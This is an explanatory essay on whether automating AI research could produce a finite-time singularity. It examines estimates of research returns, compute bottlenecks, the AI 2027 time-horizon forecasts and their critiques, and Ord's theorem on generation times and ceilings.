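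*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, interprets Epoch AI's figures differently. It takes them to mean returns (λ/β) of about 1.25, and sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. These values give an exponent of 1.08 and, if growth starts at 110% a year, a singularity after 11 years. Doubling both λ and β would leave the ratio unchanged, but the singularity would come in less than six years. An estimate of the ratio can therefore show which side of the threshold research is on, but not how soon a singularity would come.

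Ho and Whitfill repeated the calculation in 2025 and added language models, which had a higher central estimate than computer vision or reinforcement learning. They then tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after 2022. Staff grew at a rate of 85% a year, computing power at 130% and software efficiency at 110%. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, then effort grew at about 115% a year and λ/β is about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort was therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

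In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated a λ/β of exactly 1, because they assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Their sources give different growth rates for efficiency. One estimates that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would make λ/β about 0.37 or 0.83. Two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, would make it 1.1 or 2.1.

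### Why the inputs are hard to observe

Nobody knows exactly whose work to count as research effort. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that helps engineers train networks with many layers. Language models rely on it, but much of the idea came from work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the effort behind these models' improvement. Counting everyone in computer vision would include much irrelevant work. Counting staff at AI companies also misses some of the effort, since companies use ideas from universities.

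These errors can push the estimate in either direction. Universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than AI companies, so leaving universities out overstates the growth of effort and makes λ/β look too low. Counting authors but not their computers makes λ/β look too high, because computing power for experiments has grown very quickly and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from hardware.

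The companies could fill some of these gaps, but they publish little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outsiders can estimate total staff but not how many do research, and they have almost no data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. Outsiders are also unsure how much computing power went into training models released since 2024, which makes recent gains in efficiency hard to measure.

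Longer records would be of limited help, because effort and efficiency rise together when both grow steadily. Researchers then cannot tell from the data how much of a change in growth comes from λ and how much from β. In the US figures, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

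For the four kinds of software where only an average rate of progress is available, the central estimates of λ are all above 1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. This is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the problem and hope that the ratio is still usable. They also point out that an explosion would increase research effort by several orders of magnitude within a few years, far beyond anything in the data.

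### Feedback between sectors

A singularity can still be possible with a ratio below 1 for software if AI also improves the chips it runs on or earns the money to buy more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for accelerating growth with any number of sectors. Research in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

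Cunningham and colleagues explain how to calculate this. Their method starts with a list of everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, chips and data. For each pair, it finds the percentage by which the growth of one, in units per year, rises when the level of the other is 1% higher. These percentages form a square table, or matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of all the loops together, is above 1. When only software accumulates, the matrix has one entry, the returns exponent p.

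A simplified case with two sectors shows how little help software may need. Let AI labour be the product of software efficiency and hardware efficiency, with a fixed number of chips. Suppose AI does all of the software research but only a share a of the hardware research. If AI labour grows by 1%, it can sustain growth of λ/β% in software. For hardware, the figure is the hardware sector's own ratio multiplied by a. The two gains add up, so growth accelerates if

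(λ/β for software) + a × (λ/β for hardware) > 1

Chip research seems to have a high ratio. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts grew at about 5.2 times the rate of the research effort behind them. If AI does 5% of this research, hardware contributes 5% of 5.2, or 0.26. Software with a ratio of 0.8 would fall below the threshold of 1 on its own, but adding hardware's contribution raises the total to 1.06.

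Davidson and colleagues calibrated their much more detailed model to trends in AI progress. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity occurs within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The six years are counted from the complete automation of software research, not from today. The result weakens an argument against a singularity, because a low estimate for software alone no longer rules one out. But it depends on feedback loops through factories and the wider economy, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. The economic loop also looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies'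 revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund most of their spending because of what they expect AI to do later.

### Experiments and computing power

The equation with L = CA assumes that AI research requires only thinking. But researchers also train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows while the computing power available for experiments stays the same, many of the researchers may be unable to run experiments.

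Ho and Whitfill estimate the size of this effect from what companies spend. A company that spends well divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on computing yields as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. Computing's share of the budget then indicates how strongly research depends on it. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing's share was 59%. Adjusting for equity and for staff who do no research raises the share to about 75%. They use two thirds, the middle of this range.

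On this assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computers for experiments raises total research effort by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Let s be the percentage by which effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In this case s is 1/3, whereas in the original equation it was 1. The returns exponent becomes 1 + λs − β, so a singularity requires

s × λ/β > 1

When s is 1/3, λ/β must be above 3. Ho and Whitfill conclude that their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all too low.

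Defenders of the explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. The next table shows how much this effect changes the results, still with a share of two thirds for computing power.

| When AI labour becomes twice as efficient, experiments become | Rise in research effort | Singularity requires λ/β above |
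|---|---|---|
| twice as efficient | 100% | 1 |
| 1.41 times as efficient | 59% | 1.5 |
| no more efficient | 26% | 3 |

The reply is strong for experiments on small models but weaker if researchers have to test ideas at the size of the largest models, because some methods that work on a small scale fail on a large one. A company with a fixed number of computers can do only so many training runs that each use a large share of them.

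The table also assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, which requires an elasticity of substitution of at least 1. Below 1, computing power eventually sets a ceiling on the pace of research, though the ceiling can be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The example gives labour and computing power roughly equal weight. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, the same elasticity limits the gain to a factor of 7.6.

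Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the companies' mix of staff and computers changed with relative prices. In the basic version of their analysis, the two are good substitutes, which leaves a software explosion possible. In the other version, which considers computing power relative to the size of the leading models, they are strong complements, and more labour is of little use without more computers.

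The two versions differ so much because the leading models have grown quickly. The computing power used to train them has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. A company whose stock grew at the same rate as the world's would have had more computing power every year but could have run fewer full-size experiments. The data do not show which version is right, and Cunningham and colleagues still called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

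Better judgement could also reduce the need for experiments. If AI researchers chose their experiments well enough to learn as much with half the computing power, it would have the same effect as doubling their computing power. If computing power has a share of two thirds, this would raise research effort by about 59%.

Intelligence would then partly replace computing power, which the equation for efficiency does not account for. This does not refute the objection, because choosing better experiments would have to keep saving computing power at each higher level of ability, and even the most skilful researcher needs to run some experiments.

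### What the companies' figures measure

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Cunningham and colleagues list other signs of rapid change. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a later Anthropic report put the gain at about fourfold. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share was at most 1% at the start of that period.

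Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into a test for accelerating growth. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With λ/β at 1, growth accelerates only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimated the actual gain from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and found it to be roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency would then raise effort by only about half, which makes s about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration but has been getting stronger.

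This is the most direct estimate so far, but it depends heavily on the assumption that λ/β is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, λ/β is 2.1, and a gain of 9% per point is enough. The authors' alternative method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3, suggests a smaller gain. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Even 9% would require 30% to 60%, and the authors think the actual share is probably still low. The two methods may disagree because the factor, which comes from older studies, is out of date, or because engineers overestimated how much AI helps them.

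Anthropic's 26% cannot fill this gap, because it measures the share of work that AI does, not the resulting feedback. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, and people move to the remaining 74% of the work, research becomes at most 1.35 times as fast. The share rose more than 26-fold, from under 1% to 26%, but it can grow less than fourfold from here before it reaches 100%. Two companies with β = 0.5 could both report 100%, yet the one with λ = 0.8 would be heading for a singularity and the one with λ = 0.4 would not.

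Faster research is no better a measure of the exponent, because companies keep adding computers and staff, which also speed up research. Measuring the exponent would require holding both fixed and checking whether the growth rate rises as the software improves.

More computers can make progress accelerate even when the exponent is below 1. In the case with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, where AI does all the research, suppose computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. The growth rate of efficiency then starts at 110% a year, doubles in a little over two years, and eventually levels off at about 480%, with efficiency doubling every seven or eight weeks. Progress would accelerate dramatically for years, but efficiency would not reach infinity in finite time. With fixed computing power, the growth rate would fall from the start.

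With fixed computing power, early signs of a singularity would be hard to detect after a single doubling of efficiency. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 23% if the exponent is 1.3 and lowers it by 7% if the exponent is 0.9, but current estimates of the growth rate for the whole process of building a model range from about 125% to 230% a year.

Even if a measurement above 1 is correct, the acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making existing calculations run faster. Some of these improvements are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

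## Time per generation and the choice of scale, 2025 to 2026

Because λ and β are so hard to estimate, some forecasters instead extend a trend in what AI can do, most often one measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in METR's tests at the start of 2026, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019.

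### Doublings that each take 10% less time

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supported it with *Timelines Forecast*, which estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

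Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a steady doubling time, 45% to a curve on which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", and 10% to doublings that get slower.

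On the accelerating curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. Call their total S. Everything after the first doubling is a copy of the whole series at 90% of its size, so

S = 4.5 + 0.9S

which makes S 45 months, ten times the first doubling time. The horizon therefore reaches infinity at the end of 2028. The steady curve doubles exactly ten times in the same 45 months.

| Months after March 2025 | Horizon, steady doubling time | Horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
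|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 work-years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

This is the power-law equation with a returns exponent of about 1.15. Lifland and Jurkovic used the curve only up to their thresholds, so they were not forecasting an infinite horizon. But the infinity still affects their dates, because it makes them depend very little on the choice of threshold. The accelerating curve takes 37 months to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, and a threshold a thousand times higher would take only about five months more. Lifland and Jurkovic separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which brings the dates forward on every curve.

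*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, posted in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, objected to the accelerating curve. The time the curve takes to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by 0.1, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' own simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

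titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable constants. On one, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the horizon is infinite by 2030. The other has an exponent that is quadratic in time, so its growth rate rises in a straight line and it has no singularity. Its horizon in 2030 is a few months. Both fit the data about equally well.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They also fixed a bug that had made their median date about nine months earlier. Together with other corrections and improvements, this moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

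They had a good answer to the point about nanoseconds. The horizon's doubling time should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. The equation dI/dt = kI^p behaves this way if k stays the same. If the 10% rule also applied to the earlier doublings, a system that started at 15 nanoseconds would take about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon, instead of 45 months. That result is no longer absurd, but it is not evidence that the 10% figure is correct.

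Their main argument for acceleration starts from an AI that can do every task human experts can, with at least an 80% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is infinite, because there is no task length at which its success rate falls below 80%. METR's researchers had made the same point. If such an AI arrives on some finite date, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a task of infinite length would take a person forever. But the definition only requires that the success rate stay at 80% or higher as tasks get longer, so nobody has to do an infinitely long task.

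The AI Futures Project supports this with a thought experiment about human coders who run at 100 times normal speed, so they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, and they can tell when they have succeeded, they complete the task 87% of the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more ordinary mechanism, recovery from errors. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each hour of ruining its work, and cannot repair the damage. Its 80% horizon is then 22 hours. If it makes as many mistakes but always notices and repairs them, its chance of success no longer falls as tasks get longer. Redwood Research thinks that horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are already growing super-exponentially for this reason.

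These arguments make an infinite horizon plausible, but they don't settle how the horizon would get there. It could grow exponentially for years and then jump. Lifland tried to estimate how much easier the later doublings are from his own experience of coding. His guesses implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last as the horizon grows from hours to weeks, and 30% less as it grows from weeks to years. An endless series of doublings would take 14 times the effort of the first at 7%, but only 3.3 times at 30%. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this setting alone could move the date of full coding automation in the project's later model from 2028 to 2049.

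That later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because horizons appeared to be doubling faster in new data. By mid-2026 the forecasters no longer relied mainly on horizons. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", one of which is that full automation of coding may not correspond to any finite horizon.

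They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up at a factor of 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation at a factor of 20. The excess must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This simple version is an exponential, so it has no singularity, although the full model accelerates somewhat. A third method, based on revenue, gives a similar date. Kokotajlo finds the agreement somewhat reassuring, but he guessed the inputs to all three methods.

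In the same update, the AI Futures Project also added the time it takes to train a new model. A company usually has to train one before it benefits in full from a better algorithm, and the earlier versions had left out this delay. Including it made very fast explosions less likely.

### Improvement in rounds

Ord's August 2026 paper centres on this kind of delay. A differential equation assumes that every gain, however small, starts to help immediately. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, and the new model, chip or tool that each round produces can't be used until the next round.

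The equation dA/dt = A^2 shows how much this matters. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at t = 1. The version in rounds adds A^2 once per round, so that each level is A + A^2, where A is the level before. Starting from 1, the levels are

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

Each level is close to the square of the one before, and after ten rounds the level has 209 digits. This is double exponential growth, but the level is finite after every round because the sum of two finite numbers is finite.

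If a round takes one unit of time, the level is only 2 at t = 1, when the differential equation reaches infinity. If the same unit contains ten rounds, each adding a tenth of A^2, the level at t = 1 is 6.1. With a hundred rounds it is about 30. It becomes infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into the unit. Ord compares this to compound interest, where adding interest daily instead of yearly makes a modest difference to a savings account. Here, however, the frequency determines whether there is a singularity.

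The result does not depend on sudden jumps. Ord also considers a smooth equation in which the rate of change depends on the level a fixed time T earlier:

dA/dt at time t = f(A at time t − T)

During any period of length T, the right side of the equation depends only on levels from the previous period. If those levels were finite, the new ones are too, and by the same reasoning they stay finite in every later period.

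Rounds can still produce a singularity if they get shorter. Let A_n be the level after n rounds and T_n the time that round n takes, which Ord calls the generation time. His theorem is that the level has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... have a finite sum;
- the level A_n grows without bound.

To prove this, suppose first that the generation times have no finite sum. Then only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each ends at a finite level, so the level is finite on every date. If the sum is finite but the level stays below some bound, the level cannot reach infinity, so there is no singularity in this case either.

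Now suppose that both conditions hold, and let t* be the sum. For any level, some round takes A past it, because A grows without bound. That round ends before t*, because the rounds after it also take time. A therefore passes every finite level before t*, which is what a singularity means.

Both conditions must hold, however strongly one of them is met. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, round n takes a time of 1/n and multiplies the level, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 units of time. Yet it stays finite at every finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to the level. These times add up to about 100.6, when the level reaches infinity, but halfway to that point the level is only about 70. Only the second process has a singularity,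 as the theorem implies, but people living through them would have much more to fear from the first.

The theorem depends on the generation time, the length of one round, which is easy to confuse with the doubling time. A round that doubles the level in one second has the same doubling time as a round that quadruples it in two seconds. If every round of the A + A^2 example takes a year, the first five rounds multiply the level by 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but there is no singularity because each round still takes a year. A record of shrinking doubling times, like the one that Lifland and Jurkovic extended, therefore cannot show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

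Their curve also shows where a minimum generation time would become a problem. Three months before the curve reaches infinity, the horizon is 6,800 work-years. If a new model takes at least three months to train, a single generation would have to raise the horizon from 6,800 work-years to infinity.

How long a round takes depends on what AI is improving. Ord gives examples that range from decades to seconds:

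- decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips;
- months to design better pretraining;
- seconds to design a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools.

Ord expects the shortest loops, which can take only a few seconds, to run out of improvements too quickly to produce a singularity. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may get somewhat better, but the model inside stays the same. He expects AI to shorten all of these loops considerably, but thinks each has some minimum length. For example, a chip factory still takes time to make chips, however well it is designed.

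Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training by trial and error. This seems more practical than asking for λ and β, because a company knows when a training run started and finished but would have to estimate the exponents.

### What a change of scale preserves

The theorem counts rounds, but it also needs a scale for the level. Ord asks which results survive a change of scale.

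Let B be the logarithm of A. Exponential growth in A is then linear growth in B, as with chess ratings. But taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity. If A is 1/(1 − t), then B is −ln(1 − t), and both reach infinity at t = 1. B grows more slowly, and is only 13.8 when a millionth of the time is left. More generally, if neither of two scales can grow without bound unless the other does too, a singularity on one is also a singularity on the other, at the same date.

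They need not agree on the returns exponent. Suppose that dA/dt = A^1.1, which has a singularity. Since B changes at the growth rate of A, the equation for B is

dB/dt = A^0.1 = e^(0.1B)

Raising B by 1% speeds up B's growth by about 0.1B%, so the exponent measured on this scale is 0.1B. It is 0.69 when A is 1,000 (B is 6.9), and it passes 1 only when A reaches about 22,000. Someone using the logarithmic scale could therefore measure an exponent well below 1 and wrongly conclude that no singularity is coming. Users of the Epoch Capabilities Index could make this mistake, because the index is a logarithmic scale. An estimate of the exponent means little unless its author says what the level measures.

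In other cases, the choice of scale determines whether a singularity appears at all. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours, and its makers remove two of these failures every year.

| Year | Failures per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | One-hour jobs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 hours | 99.0% |
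| 1 | 8 | 125 hours | 99.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 167 hours | 99.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 250 hours | 99.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 500 hours | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The third column is exactly 100/(1 − t/5), a hyperbola with a singularity in year 5. The last column rises in a straight line to 100%. Few systems become perfectly reliable, but reaching 100% doesn't require anything physical to become infinite. Ord calls the singularity in the third column a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 contained a singularity at its edge, which physicists took decades to trace to the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

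METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI can have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable. For example, one that succeeds 85% of the time on tasks of every length has an infinite 80% horizon. Ord therefore overstates the implication when he writes that an infinite horizon would mean only that an AI does the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability. An AI with an infinite horizon might still be bad at things the tests leave out, such as learning on the job or having original ideas. Another AI could also be far more capable at the same kind of work, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power.

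So an infinite horizon at the end of 2028 would be much less extraordinary than it sounds. The generation-time theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that every round ends at a finite level, and on this scale a single new model can go from a finite horizon to an infinite one. An infinite horizon also wouldn't start an explosion by itself. A horizon measures how long a task an AI can manage, not how quickly the AI works, so Ord sees little reason for generation times to collapse when the horizon becomes infinite.

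METR's tests could not confirm an infinite horizon. Their longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR warns against using the tests to estimate longer horizons. The accelerating curve from *AI 2027* takes six doublings, or 21 months, to pass 16 hours, so METR cannot currently measure most of the difference between it and the steady curve.

### A minimum generation time and a ceiling

Ord expects one of two limits to stop a real process before any singularity. A ceiling limits the level itself. To add one to the hyperbolic equation, subtract a term that starts out tiny, for example

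dA/dt = A^2 − A^4/10^12

The two terms are equal when A is a million, so A levels off there. When A is 1,000, the subtracted term is only a millionth of the other. Growing from 1 to 1,000 takes 99.9% of the time to the supposed singularity, so almost the whole record would look like a perfect hyperbola.

Ord lists several possible ceilings of very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may each reach a limit far below what other technologies could achieve. Training data contain little about some skills, particularly those people find hard to put into words. The highest ceilings concern resources. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow. An explosion could stop at the lowest of these ceilings, so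 the resulting system need not be close to perfectly intelligent.

A minimum generation time limits the growth rate instead. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would then add the same percentage, which gives exponential growth. He combines the two limits into a sequence of phases:

1. People do the research, and the level grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
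3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. The level approaches its ceiling and flattens out.

For example, suppose that each round doubles the level. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. The table leaves out the ceiling.

| Level | Rounds always take a year | Rounds shorten to one month | Rounds shorten without limit |
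|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,024 | 10 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| about a million | 20 years | 5.3 years | 4.9 years |
| about a trillion | 40 years | 7 years | six hours before year 5 |
| infinite | never | never | 5 years |

The one-month minimum per round removes the singularity but delays the millionfold increase by less than five months. If rounds could not get shorter than six months, the delay would be longer, and the millionfold increase would take about 11 years.

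Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ord yet, so his claim that singular growth is unlikely can only be checked against the other models. It holds up well, partly because it is modest. Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity, and it is hard to think of a physical process that has no minimum duration. The AI Futures Project got a compatible result when it added training time to its simulations, which made the explosions somewhat slower.

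But the claim is only a limited objection to the economists' models, since most of their users did not expect growth to reach infinity. In the earlier case with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, software efficiency reaches infinity after 3.03 years, and three months before that it has already risen about 4,000-fold. If each new model takes three months to train, the delay slows growth well before this point and makes the last part of the curve impossible. Much of the increase could still happen, somewhat later.

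Ord also goes a little too far in the other direction when he calls super-exponential growth without a singularity "the default". With a fixed generation time, the growth rate keeps rising only if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. In his own phases the percentage gain stays the same, so once generations reach their minimum length, the growth rate levels off and growth becomes an ordinary exponential with a very short doubling time.

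Growth could be dangerous even if it stays exponential. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, so that the level at time t is what people alone would have reached at time 10t. If software efficiency would otherwise triple every year, it would instead rise 59,000-fold every year. He worries that AI capabilities would speed up more than safety research and society's ability to respond, and that larger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker ones. A company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.
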